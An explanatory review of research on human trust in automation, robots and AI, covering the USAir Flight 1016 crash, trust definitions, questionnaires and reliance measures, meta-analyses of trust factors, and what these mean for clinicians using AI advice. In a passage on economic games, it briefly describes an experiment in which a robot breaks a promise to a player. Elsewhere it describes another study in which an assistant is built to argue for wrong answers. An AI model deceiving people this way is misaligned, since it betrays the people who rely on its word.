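# Human trust in robots and AI systems: what shapes it, how it goes wrong, and what this means for clinicians who use AI advice

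## What it means to trust a machine

Researchers in psychology, robotics and human factors (the branch of engineering that studies how people work with equipment) study human trust in machines. They look at people who depend on a device whose workings they cannot fully check, such as a pilot using an autopilot, a driver in a car that steers itself, or a doctor reading a risk score calculated by software. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, trace the idea to Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might shape relations between people and automation much as it shapes relations between people. They define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

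People sometimes follow a machine that is wrong or ignore one that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the equipment's potential benefit.

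### The crash of USAir Flight 1016

On July 2, 1994, a USAir DC-9 approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, flew into a microburst, a column of air that drops out of a storm and spreads when it reaches the ground. The crash killed 37 of the 57 people aboard. *Trust in Robots*, a 2020 review by Bing Cai Kok and Harold Soh, opens with this accident. According to the review, an alert system at the airport gave the controller three warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. The controller did not trust the system and passed on only one warning, which the aircraft never received. The crew, unaware of the danger, failed to react.

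*Flight Into Terrain During Missed Approach* (1995), the official accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), supports only part of this. Three of the system's wind sensors were in alert shortly before 18:41, and the controller radioed only one of the three alerts. But that alert reached the aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder picked it up about 90 seconds before impact, and Flight Safety Australia's *Whichever way you slice it* also counts it among the messages the crew received. The crew missed a separate broadcast to all aircraft, which another controller made on a different frequency. They had also thought about wind shear already, as the captain had remarked "chance of shear" nearly two minutes before the alert.

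Distrust is harder to find in the record. The NTSB gave four probable causes. Three concern the crew, who continued into a severe storm, recognized the wind shear too late and did not set the pitch and thrust needed to escape it. The fourth is the lack of real-time hazard information from air traffic control. The contributing factors include the tower supervisor's failure to make sure that all controllers knew about the alerts and were reporting them. Neither list includes anyone's opinion of the alert system. The board's analysis comes close to describing distrust when it concludes that the controllers "chose to ignore the alarm". But it also describes the controller handling Flight 1016 as unaware of the multiple alerts, and people cannot distrust an alarm they have not noticed. The board did not reconcile the two statements.

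It is also unclear how much the missing alerts mattered. The board thought fuller weather information might have led the crew to abandon the approach sooner, but judged that they already had enough signs of a microburst to do so. A second warning system, aboard the aircraft, gave no alert, and investigators could not determine why. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the board worried that repetitive simulator training had taught crews to rely on that onboard system to identify wind shear. The accident may therefore have involved too much reliance on one machine as well as neglect of another. It illustrates how an unreported alarm can contribute to a disaster, but it is weak evidence that distrust caused one.

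### A definition in three parts

The definition of trust in Kok and Soh's review has three parts. First, trust arises only when a person is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to loss. Someone who could check every output instantly and effortlessly would not need trust. Second, trust is latent and has several dimensions. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, bodily signals or choices. A single number may not capture it, since a person might trust a robot to carry a tray but not a child. Third, trust links past experience to later behavior. For example, a run of false alarms lowers trust, which makes the person less likely to act on the next alarm.

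Kok and Soh say they chose this definition because it is useful. Treating trust as a latent quantity that changes with events makes it easy to include in probabilistic models, which a robot can use to plan its actions. Other researchers have defined trust as a belief, an attitude, a willingness or the act of relying.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place this attitude in a chain taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow.

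Both definitions treat trust as something that comes before reliance and is distinct from it, which is the point that matters most for reading experiments. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. A researcher who equated trust with use would read all these cases as distrust. The retelling of Flight 1016 seems to rest on a similar inference, that the controller did not believe the system because only one of three alerts was relayed.

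CLeAR NUS lists the three challenges that Kok and Soh set for the field: measuring trust outside the laboratory, linking trust to guarantees about how a robot will behave, and building models rich enough for real settings.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reputation and reliance

The Charlotte alert system makes a good example for separating four words that ordinary speech runs together.

Its *trustworthiness*, meaning how far it deserved to be depended on for a given task, was a property of the equipment. According to the NTSB, the upgraded software had a 62 percent probability of detecting a microburst and a 7 percent probability of false alerts. An alert therefore deserved serious attention, but the absence of one deserved much less confidence because the system would miss about 38 microbursts in 100. Its trustworthiness also depended on the task. The FAA told investigators that the people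 who installed the system had been concerned with gust fronts, a different hazard from microbursts.

*Reputation* is what people collectively think of a machine, and it can be poor even when the machine performs adequately. Internal FAA messages in 1993 had described the Charlotte system as reporting the wind inaccurately, but the board found that it performed normally on the day of the crash.

*Trust* is one person's readiness to depend on a system. Hearsay, past false alarms and past correct warnings could all have shaped each controller's trust. Nobody measured it, and the accident report gives little basis for estimating it.

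*Reliance* is the observable act, in this case radioing an alert to a pilot or keeping quiet. The controllers' handbook required them to relay such alerts, so even a controller who thought the system was worthless might have done so. Relaying an alert was therefore weak evidence that a controller trusted the system.

### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is more trust than the machine's trustworthiness warrants for the task. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less trust than it warrants. Both are states of mind. The usual terms for the corresponding acts, *misuse* and *disuse*, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. The crew of the Royal Majesty misused their navigation system, and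 the paper-mill operators disused their controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) uses both terms in the same way.

Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it. The operator then gets whatever tasks are left over. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's bad decision may stem from an earlier one by a designer or manager.

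The table shows how trust and trustworthiness combine. It simplifies by assuming that people act on their trust.

| | The person trusts the machine and relies on it | The person does not trust the machine and does without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is trustworthy for the task** | Appropriate use | Undertrust, leading to disuse |
| **The machine is not trustworthy for the task** | Overtrust, leading to misuse | Appropriate caution |

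A campaign to make people trust a machine more moves them from the right-hand column to the left. This helps people in the top row, but it leads cautious people in the bottom row to misuse the machine.

Which effect is larger depends on how often the machine is right and how much its advice can help or harm. Suppose its advice is correct with probability *p*, following correct advice brings a benefit *b*, and following wrong advice does harm *c*, both compared with ignoring the machine. Following it every time is better on average than ignoring it only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. For a machine that is right nine times in ten, this holds as long as a wrong recommendation does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. A false wind-shear alert may make an airliner repeat its approach, while a true one may prevent a crash, so alerts are worth passing on even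 when many are false. Following drug recommendations with the same accuracy could do more harm than good on average if a wrong dose can kill and a right one brings only slight relief.

A person who can tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice does better than one who always follows it or always rejects it. For this reason researchers aim for *calibration*, which Lee and See define as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They also describe *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. Resolution is poor if a large drop in performance barely changes the user's trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust a car's automatic steering on a dry motorway, trust it less in snow, and judge the automatic braking separately.

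Calibration is difficult to judge from a single event. Someone whose trust exactly matches a machine's 90 percent accuracy will still accept some wrong advice, and each of those errors will look like overtrust afterwards. Experimenters therefore measure, over many cases, how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Trust in performance and trust in intentions

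Lee and See sort people's reasons for trusting a machine into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether the person is using it as the designer intended.

Trust in a machine's performance is different from trust in the intentions behind it, just as a patient can trust a surgeon's skill but doubt his honesty. Lee and See tie a machine's purpose to its designer's intent, so trust in that purpose depends largely on whether anyone has communicated the intent to the user. A hospital doctor might accept that a program predicts long stays accurately and still suspect that managers bought it to empty beds. Better accuracy figures would not remove that suspicion. Kok and Soh cite one experiment in which trust in a robot's capability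 and trust in its intention interacted to determine how much people relied on it, which suggests that measuring only one of them can mislead.

People's reasons for trusting a machine also affect how long that trust lasts. Drawing on research into human relationships, Lee and See argue that trust is fairly stable when it has several bases but fragile when it has only one. A user who knows only that a device has worked so far has little reason to keep trusting it when it fails.

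### From robots to clinical advice

Kok and Soh use "robot" for an agent with a physical body that operates in noisy, changing surroundings, while other automation may be a computer process with no body. They admit that the line is not sharp, but the distinction matters for trust. People can judge a robot by its shape and movement before it has done any useful work. It may have to operate in homes, wards and corridors that were not set up for it, so success in one place is weaker evidence that it will succeed in the next. It also works among people, who respond to it partly as they would to a companion or a guide. In one staged emergency, people followed a robot that took a wrong turn.

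Many robots and vehicles are *semi-autonomous*, meaning they do part of a task alone and leave the rest, or the supervision, to a person. A partly automated car may steer and brake while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Reliance is then a matter of degree, because the driver decides whether to switch the system on, how closely to watch, and how soon to intervene. Lee and See make the same point about automation in general, and treat reliance as a yes-or-no choice only to simplify the discussion.

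A clinician who reads an AI recommendation faces a similar choice, though no robot is present. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions. The clinician usually cannot check how the program reached its result, has used it before or heard about it from colleagues, and must accept or reject its advice before the outcome is known. The alert system in the Charlotte tower also gave advice without a robot body, so in this respect the tower resembles a hospital ward more than a robotics laboratory.

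A machine without a body still gives some social cues, including through its wording. Lee and See report research in which dominant users liked a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Such wording matters for large language models, which are AI models that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, because every answer they give a clinician has a tone.

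In medicine, however, a clinician's trust in a machine also makes the patient vulnerable. If the machine's recommendation is wrong, the clinician who follows it risks a reprimand or a lawsuit, but the patient, who may not know that a machine gave any advice, suffers any physical harm. A passenger who trusts a self-steering car, by contrast, risks their own life.

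## How trust and reliance are measured

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) divides measures of trust into those that record what people say, how they act and how their bodies respond. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. People's answers often don't match their actions, which makes it hard to predict from questionnaires what they will do with a machine.

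### Questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire, which is meant for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12, while others report separate scores for trust and distrust.

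Robotics researchers also have their own scales, and *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, describes two of them. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale has 40 items. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or malfunction, which gives a trust score from 0 to 100 percent. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 20 items, rated from 0 to 7, that cover reliability, competence, ethics, transparency and benevolence. It gives separate scores for trust in a robot's performance and moral trust, whereas a single average would hide any difference between the two.

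Questionnaires are easy to run and can measure beliefs that never show up in behavior. But Ayoub and colleagues point out that each one measures trust only at one moment. Stopping people every few minutes to answer 12 questions also disrupts the task. McGrath, Lack and colleagues therefore developed a three-item version of the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

They also tested the full scale on 270 people, who read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed well or badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 out of 7 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly, so the scores vary with a machine's quality. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But the participants had no actual system to follow. They reported their trust and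 their intentions in the same sitting, on similar seven-point scales, which probably makes the link look stronger than it would be in use.

### Whether a scale measures the same thing in everyone

Kok and Soh's first challenge was to measure trust outside the laboratory, which depends partly on the quality of the scales. Researchers often build a scale with exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test, in which researchers state the groups in advance and check whether new data fit them. Kok and Soh found few confirmatory tests, and the only one they named was for a scale designed for automation, not robots.

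They found only one mention of *measurement invariance*, which means that a scale measures the same thing in different groups or at different times. Suppose nurses and engineers trust a robot equally, but engineers think being "wary" of any system is ordinary professional care. The engineers will agree more with "I am wary of the system" and get lower trust scores, so a researcher will report a difference in trust that does not exist.

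Later work has filled some of these gaps. Scharowski and colleagues ran a confirmatory test of the Jian scale for AI. They showed each of 1,485 people a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked properly and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers then used several measures of fit to compare a model in which all 12 items measure one thing with a model in which trust and distrust are separate. One of these measures, RMSEA, should be below 0.06. It was 0.157 for the first model and 0.103 for the second. They recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

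The two-score version fits the data better and meets the standard on two measures of fit, but it still misses the threshold on a third, RMSEA. It is also unclear whether distrust is a separate state of mind, because the five distrust items are the only negatively worded ones, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items but still averaged all 12 into one score, so two recent validations of the same questionnaire score it differently.

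The 2024 review *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a trust scale for social service robots and reports that the scale showed good fit in a confirmatory test.

Researchers have also begun to test invariance, which means checking whether a scale measures trust the same way in different groups of people. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a new scale and compares answers across nationalities and genders. The scale worked the same way across genders. Across nationalities, the items formed the same clusters and were linked to them about equally strongly, but people with the same level of trust answered some items differently depending on their nationality, so the researchers had to adjust for those items.

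Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, surveyed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia about facial recognition. They dropped two of the scale's 11 items for working poorly in some countries. One of these, a statement that the user must be cautious with the technology, performed worst in Mongolia and Malaysia. A later paper, *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), by Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, describes the scale's invariance across countries as partial. Partial invariance supports studying how trust relates to other factors within each country more than it supports ranking countries by average score.

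The 2026 paper also proposes score ranges for interpreting the scale and treats the top range, "I trust it completely", as a possible sign of overtrust. A score in that range can only be a reason to investigate, because it doesn't measure how good the machine is.

These tests compare groups of people, so they don't show whether a scale works the same way before and after a machine fails. Researchers assume it does whenever they use the scale to study how trust falls and recovers.

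### Behavior and games

Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 recent studies of trust in robots and found four main kinds of behavioral measure. Researchers may count how often a person takes over a task from the robot, or see whether the person assigns it the task at all. They may look for changes in how people act around the robot, such as how much space a pedestrian leaves in front of a self-driving car. Most often they record whether people follow the robot's advice. In one experiment, people walked blindly through a maze on a robot's instructions, and the researchers timed how long they kept obeying after it was obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle.

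When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward it. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the change in the person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a picture shows 60 toothpicks, hears a robot say 100 and settles on 70 has moved 10 out of 40, a weight of 0.25.

Measuring behavior comes closer than a questionnaire to what matters in practice, but behavior depends on more than trust. In a driving simulator study that Law and Scheutz describe, participants who believed a crash would give them a small electric shock took control from the car more often, even though the car drove the same way. They said they took over because they did not trust the car. A laboratory task with nothing at stake may therefore exaggerate how much people would rely on the same machine when errors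 have real consequences.

Two people may also make the same decision to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, according to the 2026 study *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Similarly, chat logs record what users type next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

Some researchers measure trust with economic games. In the standard trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner chooses how much to return. The amount sent is the measure of trust, but it also reflects generosity and willingness to take risks. Other games test trust in a robot's intentions. In one video game, a robot promised not to use a damaging power-up if the player made the same promise, then used it anyway. The researchers recorded whether the player retaliated.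 Retaliation may show lost trust, but it may also reflect anger or tactics.

### Gaze, skin and brain signals

Physiological measures can run continuously without interrupting the person being studied. An eye tracker can record how often a driver checks the road while the car steers itself, on the assumption that people watch a machine less when they trust it. Electrodes on the skin pick up changes in sweating, and electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity in the brain.

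These signals are hard to interpret. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation, but it also suggests less mental effort and emotional arousal. A driver on an empty road may be calm whether or not they trust the car. Many of these methods also need special equipment, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, a 2020 paper.

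Kok and Soh warned that physiological and behavioral measures, which researchers often call "objective", need the same checks as questionnaires. They found little information about the reliability of these measures. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 review, evaluates eye tracking and skin conductance by the criteria that researchers use for questionnaires, including whether a method gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to.

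### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The most useful behavioral measures for AI that gives advice depend on whether the advice was right. The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of correct advice that a person rejects.

Suppose an AI gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A user follows 72 of the 80 correct suggestions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

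| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **AI is wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The user agrees with the AI in 84 percent of cases. The user rejects 8 of the AI's 80 correct suggestions, an under-reliance rate of 10 percent, and accepts 12 of its 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60 percent. If the questions are yes-or-no, the user is right in 80 cases: the 72 where they accept a correct suggestion and the 8 where they reject a wrong one. The AI alone is also right in 80, so the user's judgment hasn't improved overall accuracy.

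Agreement alone would be misleading here. A user who agrees 84 percent of the time with an AI that is 80 percent accurate looks well calibrated but follows most of its wrong advice. The user can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since someone who followed 84 of 100 suggestions at random would be right in only about 70 cases. But the bad advice the user rejects only makes up for the good advice the user also rejects, so the user is no more accurate than the AI alone.

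If the AI is right in a share *A* of cases, and the under-reliance and over-reliance rates are *u* and *o*, the user's accuracy is *A*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *o*). The user beats the AI only when (1 − *A*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *Au*, which means rejecting more wrong suggestions than correct ones. This gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, one percentage point of under-reliance lowers the user's accuracy as much as four points of over-reliance.

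Accurate AI also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because there are fewer errors to observe. If people accept 12 of 20 incorrect recommendations, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent.

Another problem is that people can agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This design allows two finer measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

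Suppose the user in the example had already chosen the wrong answer in 7 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and kept it. The AI then misled the user in only 5 of the 12 cases where the user ended up wrong. The user started out right in the other 13 cases and stayed right in 8 of them, which gives a relative self-reliance of 62 percent. The over-reliance rate is still 60 percent because it also counts the 7 cases where the user was already wrong.

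Asking people for a first answer makes them commit to a view before they see the advice. They may behave differently if they see an AI's suggestion before forming a view. The results also may not carry over to professionals, because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices.

### When stated trust and reliance diverge

People who say they trust a machine more usually rely on it more, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023), but the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps between trust and reliance, including one whose researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

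In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each. In the fifth conversation, 61 percent of these students still adopted its answer, compared with about 40 percent expected to switch by chance. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

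The study's design probably enlarged this gap. The fifth question was one each student had been especially unsure about, and people who are unsure are easier to sway. By the fourth conversation, on a question they had felt confident about, only 35 percent gave in when the assistant disagreed. The students also rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some may have trusted it more when they chose their answer than when they rated it.

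In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it, because it was always available and did not judge them. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

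Eight students are too few to show how common this is, and the data come from their own accounts of whom they turned to for help. It can also be sensible for people to use a source they distrust when its answers are easy to check. But the study identifies a cause of reliance that trust scales don't measure. If students use AI because it is private and convenient, lowering their trust in it may not make them use it less.

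The kind of trust researchers ask about also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested experimentally whether a conversation with an AI changed people's approval of an expert. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest (standardized coefficient of 0.209).

A positive correlation between trust and agreement can be misleading when it combines different groups. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and agreement with it across all participants. But the correlations it gives for separate experimental groups are negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. This can happen when groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even though the more trusting people within each group agree less. If the reported figures are right, the overall correlation does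 not show that a person who trusts the AI more will follow it more.

Studies should measure both trust and reliance, as *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, recommends. A survey in which doctors say they distrust a diagnostic program is weak evidence that they ignore it.

### Is calibration the right aim?

Calculating the two reliance rates requires knowing which advice was correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol argued that researchers have extended trust calibration to decisions where nobody knows this.

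In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures this is appropriate reliance, since the hiker followed correct advice. But the advice covered only which path was shorter, and the hiker also had to decide whether to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

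Benk and Sokol accept calibration as an aim for "small-world" decisions, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. They object to it for "large-world" decisions, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. There may then be no correct answer to judge the advice against. The AI may also change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging the AI. They would prefer AI that helps people work out their goals and options, rather than only offering a recommendation to accept or reject.

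The best reply comes from researchers who want a stricter definition of reliance. In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed stating what each outcome is worth, calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information, and comparing people with that benchmark. This would improve on the worked example, which counts every error equally. If following a wrong suggestion did twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the user would do better than the AI despite their equal scores. Hullman and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that without such a framework, researchers can describe what people do in a study but cannot rigorously show that those people decided badly.

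Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when the decision problem is already settled. They are right, but anyone who says that a person relied too much on a machine still needs a standard for what the person should have done. Benk and Sokol would judge how well people structured the decision and chose a strategy, but they offer no way to score this. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

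Their criticism does limit where the two rates apply. If an AI classifies a lump as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it was right, so an over-reliance rate has a clear meaning. But if it recommends surgery for a frail patient, the right choice depends partly on what the patient values, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the operation. To report an over-reliance rate for decisions like this, researchers must first choose whose judgment counts as correct.

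## What shapes trust: the robot, the person and the setting

Soldiers have treated battlefield robots in very different ways. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts, the US medal for wounded soldiers. Another robot, SWORD, reached Iraq in 2007 in working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes both cases. It sorts the possible causes of trust into three groups (the robot, the person and the setting) and pools earlier studies to estimate how much each group matters.

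### The 2011 meta-analysis

Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten reported usable correlations and 11 usable experiments. They left out studies of decision aids without a body, so their results apply only indirectly to clinical software. Almost all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after a single interaction.

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. The average correlation between a robot's performance and people's trust was 0.34, so performance accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in trust.

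Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups in an experiment, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. For example, if people who work with a reliable robot rate their trust at 5.0 on average, people who work with an unreliable one rate it at 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.7. The average person in the higher-trust group then trusts the robot more than about three-quarters of the other group do. *d* and *r* have different scales. With groups of equal size, the overall *d* of 0.71 converts to an *r* of about 0.33, so it is somewhat stronger than the overall *r* of 0.26, rather than nearly three times as strong.

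The table shows the averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the correlations.

| Factors | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Studies | Experimental effect (*d*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| – performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| – attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
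| Person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Setting | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |

Performance has the largest effect by both measures, though only two experiments tested it. The correlational results for performance also varied widely, and sampling error explains only about 3 percent of that variation. The average correlation of 0.34 therefore probably combines situations in which performance matters a great deal with others in which it matters little. The evidence on robot attributes is harder to interpret, because the correlational studies found almost no link with trust while the experiments found a moderate effect.

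The results for personal factors are the easiest to misread, because an interval from 0.00 to 0.19 is consistent with no connection to trust and also with a connection half as strong as that of performance. The experimental estimate is even weaker evidence. It combines two studies, which found effects of 0.01 and −0.88, and the average of −0.02 gives almost no weight to the second. Pooling different traits can also hide real effects. For example, if self-confident people trust robots less and people with robot experience trust them more, the two effects could cancel out.

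Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics do not matter. They listed prior experience, training, self-confidence, personality and workload among the topics researchers had barely studied. Later work has sometimes repeated the numbers without this warning. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, still ranks the groups in the order robot, environment, human. The 2011 data do not support ranking the environment above the person, since the two intervals are almost identical.

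### What later analyses changed

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, confirmed that all three groups affect trust and identified more individual factors within each. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports the update's correlations with trust as 0.60 for robot performance, 0.45 for robot attributes, 0.27 for people's abilities and 0.22 for their other characteristics. The interval for the last of these, 0.14 to 0.30, excludes zero. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but they suggest that the 2011 result for people reflected a lack of data.

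In the update, the robot still influences trust more than the person does. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports the same ranking and gives satisfaction with the interaction as an example of a human factor that the update found significant. But a robot that works well probably makes people both satisfied and trusting, so some of the person's apparent influence may come from the robot.

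Trust requires vulnerability. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the kind of vulnerability matters, combining 36 effects from 21 studies. Without four outliers, the average effect was 0.33, on a scale almost the same as *d*. A new study could plausibly find anything from a slight fall in trust (−0.12) to a large rise (0.78).

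The effect was 0.49 when people had to depend on a robot without knowing how competent it was. It was about 0.26 when the robot asked for personal information, about the same in games with money at stake, and 0.13 near a large, heavy robot. Only the first effect differed reliably from zero, and McKenna and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on performance. Their analysis only weakly supports this advice, because the four situations did not differ reliably from one another (p = 0.53) and the first effect may be the largest by chance. In addition, many of the experiments in the first situation varied the robot's voice, gaze or wording rather than its skill.

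For AI more broadly, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues analyzed 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability and human likeness were both significant factors, and some influences had no bearing on how well the AI performed. In *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk about this work, Hancock called rigorous research on the subject "threadbare", with context among the least-studied areas. Hancock also warned that designers could use the model to increase trust in malevolent systems. The analysis excluded medical populations, so it provides little evidence about patients.

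Newer syntheses mostly study acceptance of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents* draws on more than 119,000 people and finds that acceptance depends on an AI's capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and its human likeness. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, found across 40 studies that perceived usefulness affects acceptance through trust and attitudes. People can accept a system without trusting it much, as the students who used AI at 2 AM did, so results on acceptance do not replace the estimates for trust. But if resistance changes as quickly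 as Zehnle and colleagues suggest, averages from studies of 1990s and 2000s robots may not describe how people see current machines.

### Three layers of trust

In a 2015 review of trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed three layers of trust. Unlike a division into robot, person and setting, these layers show when each cause of trust acts. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk and the person's expertise in the task. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about a particular system, whether from its reputation or from using it.

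Personality is the best-studied part of disposition. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a predictor of whether people accept robots. Personality can affect trust and reliance differently. In the *Personalized to Persuade* experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom read experts' advice on a flood-defense budget and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. Agreeable and conscientious people trusted the assistant more, but agreeable people were less likely to follow its advice, perhaps because they didn't want to contradict the experts.

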